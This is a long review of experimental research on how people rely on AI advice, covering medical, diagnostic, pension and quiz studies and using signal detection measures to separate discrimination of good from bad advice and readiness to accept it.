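People can end up with a wrong answer by ignoring good advice as well as by accepting bad advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance. Researchers who worry about underreliance argue that people form their own answers first and stick to them when an AI disagrees. They also argue that people discount advice because it came from an AI, even when the AI is right more often than they are.

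### One text, three labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, registered their analysis plans and then ran two experiments with 2,280 people. Participants read four short exchanges from a digital health platform, in which someone got an answer to a question about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. The researchers told a third of the participants that a physician had written the answers, a third that an AI had, and a third that the two had worked together.

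Everyone read the same text. The researchers had drafted it with ChatGPT 3.5, and a physician had edited it and checked it for accuracy. The joint label was therefore the true one, and the advice contained no known errors.

In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated answers as more reliable and more empathetic when they were labeled as a physician's rather than an AI's, by 0.28 and 0.27 standard deviations respectively. Answers labeled as the joint work of a physician and an AI were rated no higher than those labeled as an AI's. The second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the British population, gave similar results. Its participants were also less willing to follow the advice when told that an AI had been involved, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

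These differences are small. With a gap of 0.3 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person from the physician group would give a higher rating than one from the AI group about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label made no difference. The label didn't affect how easy people found the text to understand, so they didn't mark it down on every measure.

A reader who knows only an answer's label may have good reason to prefer a physician's answer. Giving lower ratings to the joint answers is harder to defend, because the second experiment described them as a chatbot's work that a licensed doctor had revised and supplemented.

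All of these figures are ratings of scenarios. Participants imagined themselves in someone else's place, couldn't ask questions of their own, and had no treatment to accept or refuse. At the end of the second experiment, they could save a link to the fictitious platform. Of those who thought it ran on AI, 18.5 per cent did so, compared with 19.3 per cent of those who thought it offered physicians, a difference well within chance.

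In other experiments, people also gave lower ratings when AI was involved. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if the description mentioned AI, even when the doctor used it only for administration. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible from a nurse than from an AI, but the source mattered less than whether the advice matched their intuitions.

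### When the AI disagrees

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, looked at what people did with advice. They reanalyzed ten data sets containing more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, some of them doctors and others online workers. Only one of the ten used a chatbot:

| What people judged | Adviser | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Whether news headlines were true | ChatGPT 3.5 | 52% |
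| Whether beer and book reviews were positive (two data sets) | Text classifier based on RoBERTa | 84% |
| Whether hotel reviews were genuine | Support vector machine | 87% |
| Whether videos were deepfakes | Video classifier | 78% |
| Whether skin lesions were cancerous (two data sets) | Image classifiers | 83% and 80% |
| What kind of lesion a colonoscopy showed (two data sets) | Medical imaging system | 79% |
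| Whether offenders would be rearrested | Statistical model | 67% |

ChatGPT's figure is low partly because Berger and colleagues counted "unsure" as wrong. ChatGPT identified 90 per cent of the false headlines but answered "unsure" for 65 per cent of the true ones. RoBERTa is an early language model, but in these experiments it only labeled each review as positive or negative. The combined results therefore mostly show how people respond to a bare verdict or a probability, and provide little evidence about how they respond to a chatbot's arguments.

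Across the data sets, the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, and it disagreed with the person in about a third of cases. When only the AI was right (21 per cent of all cases), people adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time. When only the person was right (13 per cent), they kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time. These two rates correspond to relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

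In 100 such cases, people would get 69 right alone. The AI would be right in 21 of the cases they got wrong, and its advice would correct about 7 of those. It would be wrong in 13 of the cases they got right, and its advice would mislead them in about 3 of those. With the advice, they would get 73 or 74 right. If they always deferred to the AI, they would gain all 21 and lose all 13, and get 77 right.

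Other estimates from the same analysis make people's own choices look slightly worse. Compared with people who had no advice, people with advice were right about 5.5 percentage points more often when the AI was right and about 5.3 points less often when it was wrong. Given how often the AI was right, the advice added only about 3 right answers in 100 overall.

Berger and colleagues compared these choices with a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately and a second person settles any disagreement. They simulated it using answers that people had given without advice. When only the AI was right, the second person sided with it in 71 per cent of cases, while people who saw the AI's advice adopted it about half as often. The second person also sided with the AI more often when it was wrong (53 per cent against 20), but those cases were less common.

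People who started with a wrong answer usually kept it even after seeing the right one, in cases that most people could solve unaided. Stubbornness may not fully explain this, since people who get a case wrong may be worse at such cases than the average person.

#### How far the arithmetic goes

The averages combine tasks with very different results. People sorting hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time alone, and the classifier advising them was right 87 per cent of the time, so always following it would have raised their accuracy by 36 percentage points. People judging book reviews were right 88 per cent of the time and their adviser 84 per cent, so always following the advice would have lowered their accuracy by 4 points.

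The result also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If people had always deferred, they would have corrected about 14 more wrong answers per 100 cases but abandoned about 10 more right ones. If being misled is more than about a third worse than missing a correction, people did better by choosing for themselves than they would have by always deferring.

The 34 per cent figure is also somewhat uncertain. In six of the data sets, Berger and colleagues could see each person's answer before and after the advice. In the other four, including the one with ChatGPT, they had to infer switching by comparing people who saw advice with people who didn't. For these four, they entered an adoption rate of zero wherever everyone in the comparison group already agreed with the AI, which lowers the average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians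 who got advice from a language model adopted correct advice in 64.3 per cent of the cases where they had first been wrong.

### A pension recommendation, half followed

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied advice from language models on a decision with no single right answer. In the spring of 2024, they asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary pension balance among eleven investment products. Participants then saw a division recommended by an AI and could revise their own. Their bonus depended on how their final portfolio performed in a simulation.

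Half the participants saw an aggressive recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo, and half saw a cautious one from GPT-4o. Both models had worked from the same table of returns and risks that participants saw. Participants knew only that the advice came from an AI.

After seeing the recommendation, 81 per cent of people changed their portfolios, and 95 per cent of those moved towards the advice. Those who made changes gave the advice an average weight of 0.51, and the average across everyone was 0.41. Choi and colleagues extended the weight-of-advice measure, which applies to a single number, to a list of eleven by measuring how far each person moved in the direction of the recommendation. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37 per cent as large as the difference between the two recommendations.

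Some participants overrated their own choices. When Choi and colleagues asked afterwards, 27 per cent believed that their first portfolio had a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3 per cent. Those who wrongly believed it moved their portfolio about 14 per cent of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26 per cent for everyone else. But people who had decided to ignore the advice may have rated their own portfolio more highly to justify the decision.

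It isn't clear that participants should have followed the advice more closely. The right amount of risk depends on the saver, and two models with identical information gave very different advice. GPT-4 Turbo recommended putting 30 per cent of the money into one very risky product, while GPT-4o recommended 5 per cent.

Neither model gave consistent answers, either. Choi and colleagues put the same request to each model 100 times and used its most common answer, which appeared 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o. Which recommendation people received also made no detectable difference to their return relative to risk. People who moved only halfway toward the advice were therefore not clearly making a mistake.

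### Doctors and a model that outscored them

Diagnosis is a better test because the cases have right answers and the models score well on them. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians up to six difficult cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

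Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

Some of the physicians may never have seen the GPT-4 answers that scored 92 per cent, so the trial doesn't show that they ignored excellent advice. The researchers got those answers with a prompt they had refined over several rounds. The physicians wrote their own questions, and 9 of the 25 who had access to GPT-4 had never used it before or had used it only once.

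Goh and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompts may explain the gap. The physicians may also have stuck with their first idea or dismissed correct advice, and the scores alone don't show which of these happened.

#### Later trials

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same cases and scoring method, but the physicians did much less of the prompting themselves. 70 physicians pasted each case into a custom version of GPT-4, which produced its own assessment, compared it with the physician's, and listed where the two agreed and disagreed. One group saw the AI's assessment before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first.

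*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on complex kidney cases with 97 participants, most of them nephrologists working in France. Those in the AI group listed up to three diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestion, and could then revise their list.

| Trial | Adviser | Without it | With it | Model alone |
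|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4, doctors' own prompts | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | GPT-4, customized | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5, fixed suggestions | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The first two trials give scores out of the available points, and the third gives the share of answers that included the right diagnosis.

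With the customized model, physicians came within a few points of the AI, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. Among those who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in only 12. This suggests that many physicians in the earlier trial failed to get good advice from GPT-4, rather than rejecting it. The comparison isn't exact, because the trials were a year apart and had different physicians and graders.

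Other trials also found gains. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients, with or without GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that the physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case.

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students named the right diagnosis in 77.5 per cent of cases with ChatGPT-4o and 32.4 per cent without it. They also did better than the model alone. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and others in which doctors took a course on using AI and then scored 71.4 per cent with a language model, against 42.6 per cent without.

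Sánchez (2026) concludes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that AI assistance has not improved open-ended diagnosis, but this conclusion is based only on the trial by Goh and colleagues and is out of date.

The kidney trial gives the clearest evidence that people rely too little on a language model. Doctors first gave a wrong answer in 178 cases where GPT-5 had the right one. They corrected 85 of these, or 48 per cent, and left 93 wrong. Only 1 of their 69 right first answers became wrong after a bad suggestion. (The 69 seem to include cases where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor, so this figure doesn't give an RSR.)

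The doctors would have done better by always deferring to GPT-5, even if it was wrong in all 69 of the cases they first got right. In that case, deferring would have gained 178 right answers and lost 69, for a net gain of 109, while the doctors' own choices gained 84.

The doctors could also have used the advice without giving up their favorite diagnosis, because they could list three. Yet they changed their lists in fewer than half of all cases. Some of this may have been lack of effort, since Bentegeac and colleagues didn't pay participants. The cases were also tidy written summaries, and doctors used to real patients may have reason to be more cautious about a model's suggestions.

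### Distrust of AI, or of any adviser?

None of these behavioral results includes a human adviser for comparison. Choi and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1997 in which people moved towards another person's advice but still gave their own first judgment too much weight. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting, and it might explain all the behavior in the studies above without any particular distrust of AI.

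In experiments with numerical advice, mostly from human advisers, people give the advice an average weight of about 0.4, less than the 0.5 that an equally accurate adviser deserves. The weight in the pension experiment was almost the same, at 0.41. However, people tend to give more weight to advice on questions with no single right answer, so they may still distrust AI somewhat. The tasks differ too much for this comparison to show whether they do.

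Reis and colleagues did separate the two explanations, by giving participants identical advice and changing only its label. They found some distrust of AI in particular, but only in ratings. One of the skin-lesion experiments that Berger and colleagues collected could have provided the same test for behavior, because the original researchers told some dermatologists that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from their peers. Berger and colleagues used only the AI group, so their analysis can't show whether dermatologists relied more on advice they thought came from peers.

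The two explanations call for different remedies. If people distrust AI, showing them its track record might help, but it would help less if they discount every adviser in much the same way. Choi and colleagues cite work by Balakrishnan and others in which people combined their own forecasts with an algorithm's but hardly adjusted the weight they gave each forecast to how informative it was.

One explanation for egocentric discounting is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for the adviser's. A chatbot can give its reasons, whereas the advisers in most older experiments did not. Choi and colleagues tested this explanation by showing half of their participants a short rationale with the recommendation. People's portfolios reflected 41 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations with a rationale and 32 per cent without. The gap is in the expected direction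 but could easily be due to chance.

Another explanation is that people resist changing an answer once they have given it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians in both groups knew that their adviser was an AI, and the groups differed only in whether they saw its analysis before or after answering. Those who saw it before answering scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, although the difference in overall scores was not significant.

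Physicians who answered first may have received less useful advice than the other group, though. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to assess each case independently, but they saw signs that it drew on the physician's answers when it had them.

A comparison with Shaw and Nave's trick problems supports the same conclusion. Their participants could consult the assistant before answering, and by the rough estimate above, right advice corrected about 85 per cent of the answers they would have got wrong. The doctors in the kidney trial had already written down a diagnosis when they saw the advice, and the comparable figure was 48 per cent. Experienced doctors have better grounds for confidence than online workers, which may account for much of the difference. But a general dislike of AI advice should have held back both groups, and the online workers showed little sign of it.

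## The view that the main failure is telling good advice from bad

People who consulted Shaw and Nave's assistant followed most of its answers, while people in the data sets that Berger and colleagues combined rejected most of the AI advice that contradicted them. Researchers who hold the third view see the same weakness in both groups, who treated right and wrong advice too much alike. Asking whether they trusted the adviser too much or too little misses this weakness. If someone can't tell good advice from bad, making them more cautious protects some of their right answers but also leads them to reject some advice that would have corrected their mistakes. Making them more trusting has the opposite effect.

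### Measuring discrimination separately from readiness

Signal detection theory gives a way to measure separately how well people tell good advice from bad and how readily they accept advice. Two guards may hear equally well but differ in how much noise they need before sounding the alarm. A guard who responds to every noise will catch every burglar but raise many false alarms, while one who waits for breaking glass will raise few false alarms but miss some burglars.

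The theory assumes that each piece of advice gives a person some impression of how likely it is to be right, and that the person follows the advice if the impression is strong enough. The strength of these impressions follows one bell curve for right advice and another for wrong advice, with a higher average for right advice. The theory describes each person with two numbers, the distance between the curves and the strength of impression the person requires before following advice.

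The calculation uses the cases where the person and the adviser disagree and one of them is right. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the person follows, which is the same as RAIR. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that the person follows, or 100 per cent minus RSR. Each rate is then turned into a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50 per cent has a z-score of 0, 69 per cent has 0.5 and 84 per cent has 1, while 31 and 16 per cent have −0.5 and −1. The two measures are

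discrimination: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of 0 means the person follows right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means they tend to follow advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means they tend to reject it.

Suppose four people each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with the same adviser. On 50 questions both the person and the adviser are right, on 30 only the adviser is, on 10 only the person is, and on 10 neither is.

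| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 80 |
| Boris | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 78 |
| Clara | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | +0.5 | 73 |
| David | 84% | 84% | 0 | −1.0 | 77 |

Anna, Boris and Clara are equally good at telling right advice from wrong. Clara would rank first in a study that counted only accepted errors, but she has the lowest score. Even David, who can't tell good advice from bad at all, scores higher, because this adviser is right in three quarters of the disagreements and Clara rejects half of its corrections.

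Anyone who always followed this adviser would score 80. With a d′ of 1, the best possible threshold gives about 81, so moderate discrimination adds very little here. A d′ of 2 would raise the best possible score to about 85.

People can have a positive d′ without judging the advice itself. Hits come from questions that a person first got wrong, and false alarms from questions they first got right. Someone who switches whenever they feel unsure of their own answer will therefore have a positive d′ even without reading the adviser's reasons, provided they feel less sure when they are wrong.

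### What the theory predicts for different advisers

Berger and colleagues built these two measures into a formula for how often a person will be right after seeing advice. Call the person's accuracy P and the AI's accuracy A, and assume that their errors are independent:

accuracy with advice = P × A + P × (1 − A) × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − P) × A × hit rate

The three terms cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right, where the person is right and rejects incorrect advice, and where the person is wrong and accepts correct advice. The formula assumes that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

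The hotel and book reviews show how much a person's score depends on P and A. For the hotel reviews (P = 51 per cent, A = 87 per cent), the formula gives someone with Boris's discrimination and neutral threshold a score of about 78 per cent, well below the 87 per cent they would get by accepting every answer. For the book reviews (P = 88 per cent, A = 84 per cent), it gives Boris about 91 per cent, better than he or the AI would do alone.

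Berger and colleagues find the same contrast in the real results. The people sorting hotel reviews were poor at telling good advice from bad and also took too little of it. They could have matched or beaten the procedure in which a second person settles disagreements just by taking more advice. The people judging book reviews already had a nearly neutral threshold for taking advice, so they could have done so only by getting much better at telling good advice from bad. Across all the data sets and the versions with explanations, the model correctly predicted whether advice or the second person would give better results in 37 of 41 comparisons.

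Their conclusion only partly supports this view. They attribute the poor results of AI advice both to people's trouble telling good advice from bad and to a general reluctance to take advice. The AI advice came mostly from classifiers.

### Both errors among 46 physicians

Tirtha Chanda and colleagues provide a fuller test with a language model in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They built CORA, a system that searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook and gives the most relevant passages to the language model Llama-4 Scout. The model then chooses an answer and lists the passages it used.

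The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, marked whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them whether they or CORA had been right.

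Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The published counts can be arranged as follows:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

RAIR was 110 out of 171, or 64.3 per cent, and RSR was 31 out of 48, or 64.6 per cent. The physicians missed 61 corrections and gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice. (They also dropped six right answers that CORA had agreed with.)

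CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (473 + 171), or 87.5 per cent. The physicians would have scored about five points higher than they did if they had always followed it, and would have reached 94 per cent if they had chosen correctly at every disagreement.

Both errors therefore occurred in one study, among the same physicians using the same system. Their d′ was 0.74 and their c was almost exactly 0, so they could tell right advice from wrong to some extent and had no general leaning towards accepting or rejecting it. That neutral threshold was too cautious, at least if both errors are equally bad, because CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements. Always following it would have corrected 61 more wrong answers but replaced 31 right answers with wrong ones. The physicians' own choices were better only if giving up a right answer is at least about twice as harmful as missing a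 correction.

#### Judging the citations

The physicians' ratings of the cited passages help explain their choices. The next table separates disagreements in which the physician found at least one passage supportive from those in which they found none.

| | At least one supportive | None supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Wrong advice rejected (RSR) | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
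| d′ | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| c | −0.56 | +0.91 |

Physicians who thought the citations supported the answer followed most of the advice, and those who saw no support rejected most of it. The largest difference was in c, which measures the overall tendency to follow advice, whether right or wrong. Physicians who saw support followed wrong advice almost as readily as right advice.

The ratings did distinguish good advice from bad to some extent. Physicians found support in 71 per cent of the cases where CORA would have corrected them and in 48 per cent of those where it would have misled them. But they gave too much weight to a lack of support. Even in the 75 disagreements where they found none, CORA was right twice as often as they were, yet they followed it only 19 times.

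These results show only an association, because the researchers didn't randomly assign which answers had convincing citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have read them generously because the answer had already persuaded them. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions, and the uncertainty range for RSR is 17 to 53 per cent with support and 79 to 100 per cent without it. The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show whether citations did more good than harm.

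Chanda and colleagues point out that no passage could have supported a wrong answer. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the claim attached to it, and physicians often failed to notice when this happened.

### The same measures across studies

The same calculation is possible for several experiments from earlier sections. The people in every row below saw advice without any special warning or aid, apart from CORA's citations.

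| Study and adviser | Advice wrong | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave: GPT-4o, trick problems (rough estimates) | About 50% | 85% | 60% | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Bo and colleagues: GPT-4o, LSAT questions | 50% | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Chanda and colleagues: Llama-4 with citations | 12.5% | 64% | 35% | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Berger and colleagues: ten data sets, mostly classifiers | 23% | 34% | 20% | 0.4 | +0.6 |
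| Schemmer and colleagues: text classifier, hotel reviews | 50% | 30% | 28% | 0.0 | +0.6 |

In all five, participants were at best modestly able to tell good advice from bad, as the third view predicts. But their readiness to follow advice varied greatly across the five, and this explains most of the contrast between the experiments cited for too much reliance and those cited for too little. Shaw and Nave's participants seem to have told good advice from bad at least as well as the people in the combined data sets. They looked far more gullible because they accepted much more of both good and bad advice.

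The comparison is rough because the tasks differ in difficulty and because Bo and colleagues count a switch from one wrong answer to another as following wrong advice. The doctors in the kidney trial may be an exception, since only once did a bad suggestion lead them to abandon a right answer, but it isn't clear how often GPT-5 wrongly contradicted them.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

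If the main failure is that people are poor at telling good advice from bad, a useful change to a chatbot would widen the gap between how often people follow its right answers and how often they follow its wrong ones. A change that only makes people follow both more often, or both less often, affects how readily they accept advice without helping them judge it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources separately. They gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw each question beside an answer from an invented chatbot called Theta. The researchers prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT-4o and the search tool Perplexity, and made half of them wrong. Some answers came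 with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +0.10 |

People agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer usually looked more plausible. Participants also gave no first answer, so the table includes people who would have chosen the same answer without Theta. These values of d′ can therefore be compared with one another, but not with those in the earlier tables.

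Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they mainly made people more willing to follow the advice. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so people became slightly better at telling them apart. Even with sources, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

Whether explanations or sources work better depends on how often the chatbot is right. In the experiment, half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and people got 48 per cent of questions right with explanations alone and 53 per cent with sources alone. If the chatbot had been right nine times in ten and people had responded in the same way, they would have got about 72 per cent right with explanations and 69 per cent with sources. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore make explanations look worse than they would be in ordinary use.

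The links were relevant and mostly accurate, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one, and only 45 did so on all four questions that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links and didn't click. Most of the people who clicked still ended up with Theta's wrong answer. They may also have been more careful anyway, since they chose to click.

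Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's explanation for its claim about Brazil gave the country's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with these three explanations 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for the other nine. The difference could be partly due to the three questions involved, since the researchers hadn't assigned contradictions to answers at random. No right answer contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether people would also agree less often with a right answer if its explanation contradicted itself.

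In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT-4o. The model made its own mistakes, and people could ask it as many questions as they liked. Their final answers agreed with 33 of the model's 34 correct first answers and 9 of its 13 wrong ones. They then repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking the model why its answer might be wrong. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases, though their confidence rose in 19 of the 47. Many of those who avoided one of the model's errors had checked a source.

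Explanations from older systems also had no clear overall effect on how well people told good advice from bad or how readily they followed it, according to Berger and colleagues' analysis of 16 sets of results covering about 50,000 decisions. In each set, a classifier's advice came with highlighted words, heatmaps, examples or information about its accuracy.

### Warnings, highlighted words and missing conclusions

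Bo and colleagues also compared three changes to GPT-4o's advice, with about 100 people in each group. One was a fixed disclaimer that reminded people to verify the information. Another was red highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The third removed the conclusion, so that people had to work it out from the model's reasoning. The LSAT results were:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | d′ |
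|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| No stated conclusion | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

Highlighting and removing the conclusion each helped people reject wrong advice, but people also seemed to follow less of the right advice. Only the disclaimer improved results on both counts, and only its group had a significantly better ratio of right to wrong advice followed.

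That result may not be reliable. The same disclaimer appeared under right and wrong answers, so it could have helped people tell them apart only by making them think harder. But people who saw it spent hardly any more time on the advice than people who didn't. The researchers also compared this ratio twelve times across the two tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and one result with p = 0.04 could easily arise by chance. The disclaimer didn't significantly improve the ratio when people estimated the number of beans in a jar.

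The jar task also gives the clearest case of a change only in how ready people were to follow advice. When Bo and colleagues left out the final step of GPT-4o's calculation, the share of helpful estimates that people moved towards fell from 91 to 67 per cent, and the share of harmful ones from 85 to 57 per cent. People became much less ready to follow advice but no better at choosing which advice to follow. The d′ calculated from these shares was 0.30 with the ordinary advice and 0.26 with the final step missing.

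Highlighting helped the car buyers more in the study by Spatharioti and colleagues, where it marked the wrong measurement itself and people could ask again. In an LSAT argument, a doubtful word may not be where the reasoning fails, and participants could not ask about it.

People's confidence didn't help them notice their mistakes. On the LSAT questions, participants' confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about the advice than after they made the right one.

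### Labels that state the adviser's confidence

Advice can also come with a stated level of confidence. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After giving a first answer, people saw advice labeled with high, medium or low confidence. They believed the advice came from an AI, but no language model was involved. The researchers had scripted it to be right on exactly half of the puzzles.

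The confidence labels were well calibrated on eight puzzles, with high confidence for right advice and low confidence for wrong advice. They were misleading on seven, where this was reversed, and showed medium confidence on the other five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after advice with well-calibrated labels and by 2 points after advice with misleading ones.

People may have just followed the confidence labels, which is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that they may have sensed when the labels were misleading. A misleading label on wrong advice is one that marks it as high confidence, and people accepted such advice more often than wrong advice marked as low confidence. They also rejected right advice much more often when it was marked as low confidence. People who followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice would produce the same pattern without noticing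 whether the labels were accurate.

An accurate confidence label can therefore spare people much of the work of telling good advice from bad. They don't have to be able to check the answer if they are willing to treat confident and hesitant advice differently, as these participants were. When the label is inaccurate, that same willingness makes them more likely to follow bad advice or reject good advice.

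The size of the effect is uncertain. Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves. Nobody received advice without a label, so it is unknown how people would have done with the answers alone.

### A friendlier chatbot

A chatbot's tone doesn't indicate whether its answer is right, but it can still affect what people do. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that gave wrong answers to half of the questions. For some participants it wrote neutrally, while for others it gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and an opening compliment on the question. People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, even though they could search the web and use other chatbots. Participants rated even the neutral version somewhat warm,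 at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for the warm version.

The experiment also recorded which web pages people visited. Some people checked nearly every answer and others checked none. Their general opinion of chatbots was a better predictor of whether they checked than the particular answer was, although the researchers measured these opinions after the questions. Similarly, in the study by Kim and colleagues, most people opened no sources and a minority opened them every time.

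People who can't judge an answer by reading it could still check the doubtful ones, but many seem to have a fixed habit of checking or not checking. This is poor discrimination at an earlier stage, when people decide which answers to check. Checking also didn't always help. Using another AI tool predicted higher accuracy, but visiting ordinary web pages didn't, perhaps because the researchers had picked questions on which search results conflict.

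### When people can't check the answer

Telling people to follow good advice and reject bad advice is of little use to those who can't tell which is which. Someone with no medical training may read two explanations of a rash, one right and one wrong, and find them equally convincing. They can still decide how readily to follow the chatbot on questions of that kind by comparing how often it is likely to be right with how often they are. For them, the practical question is whether they rely on it too much or too little.

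The dermatology results show how much readiness to follow advice can matter, even for experts. With the physicians' actual d′ of 0.74, the best threshold would have had them follow about 98 per cent of CORA's right advice and 91 per cent of its wrong advice. They would then have got about 172 of the 219 disagreements right, compared with the 141 they actually got right and the 171 they would have got right by always following CORA. Without better discrimination, nearly all of their possible improvement would have come from following CORA more often. This again assumes that the two kinds of error are equally harmful.

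People respond when they learn how good an adviser is. In one version of Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan's hotel-review experiment, participants saw the classifier's predictions and a statement of its accuracy. Berger and colleagues estimate that they scored about 13 percentage points higher than participants who saw only the predictions. They still fell well short of the classifier's own 87 per cent accuracy.

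Without such information, people may also set their threshold badly. Berger and colleagues divided participants by their accuracy without advice and found no systematic difference in how readily the better and worse performers took advice, although a novice generally has more reason than an expert to follow a good adviser. CORA's physicians didn't know how accurate it was, so a neutral threshold was a reasonable guess.

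Changing how readily people accept advice can also improve their results only so far. A person who always follows an adviser can never do better than the adviser. The physicians had right answers to 48 questions that CORA got wrong, and they could have kept all of those while accepting its 171 corrections only by getting better at telling its good advice from its bad.

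## Whether ratings of an adviser predict what people do

Much of the evidence that people trust AI too little comes from ratings, while much of the evidence that they rely on it too much comes from their choices. In experiments by Reis and colleagues, participants gave lower ratings to medical answers labeled as an AI's, whereas Shaw and Nave found that people copied a rigged assistant. Both conclusions could be right if people tend to rate an AI low and then do what it recommends. But some research finds the opposite, that people rate AI well but favor it less when they have to decide.

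### Judging advice and acting on it

*The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, a meta-analysis by Jin, Yang and colleagues, separated earlier results by what participants had to do. Bystanders evaluated content from a person or an AI without acting on it, while decision-makers had to accept or reject a recommendation. Decision-makers generally preferred human advice, but bystanders showed no significant preference. The decision-makers' preference weakened when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little personal relevance.

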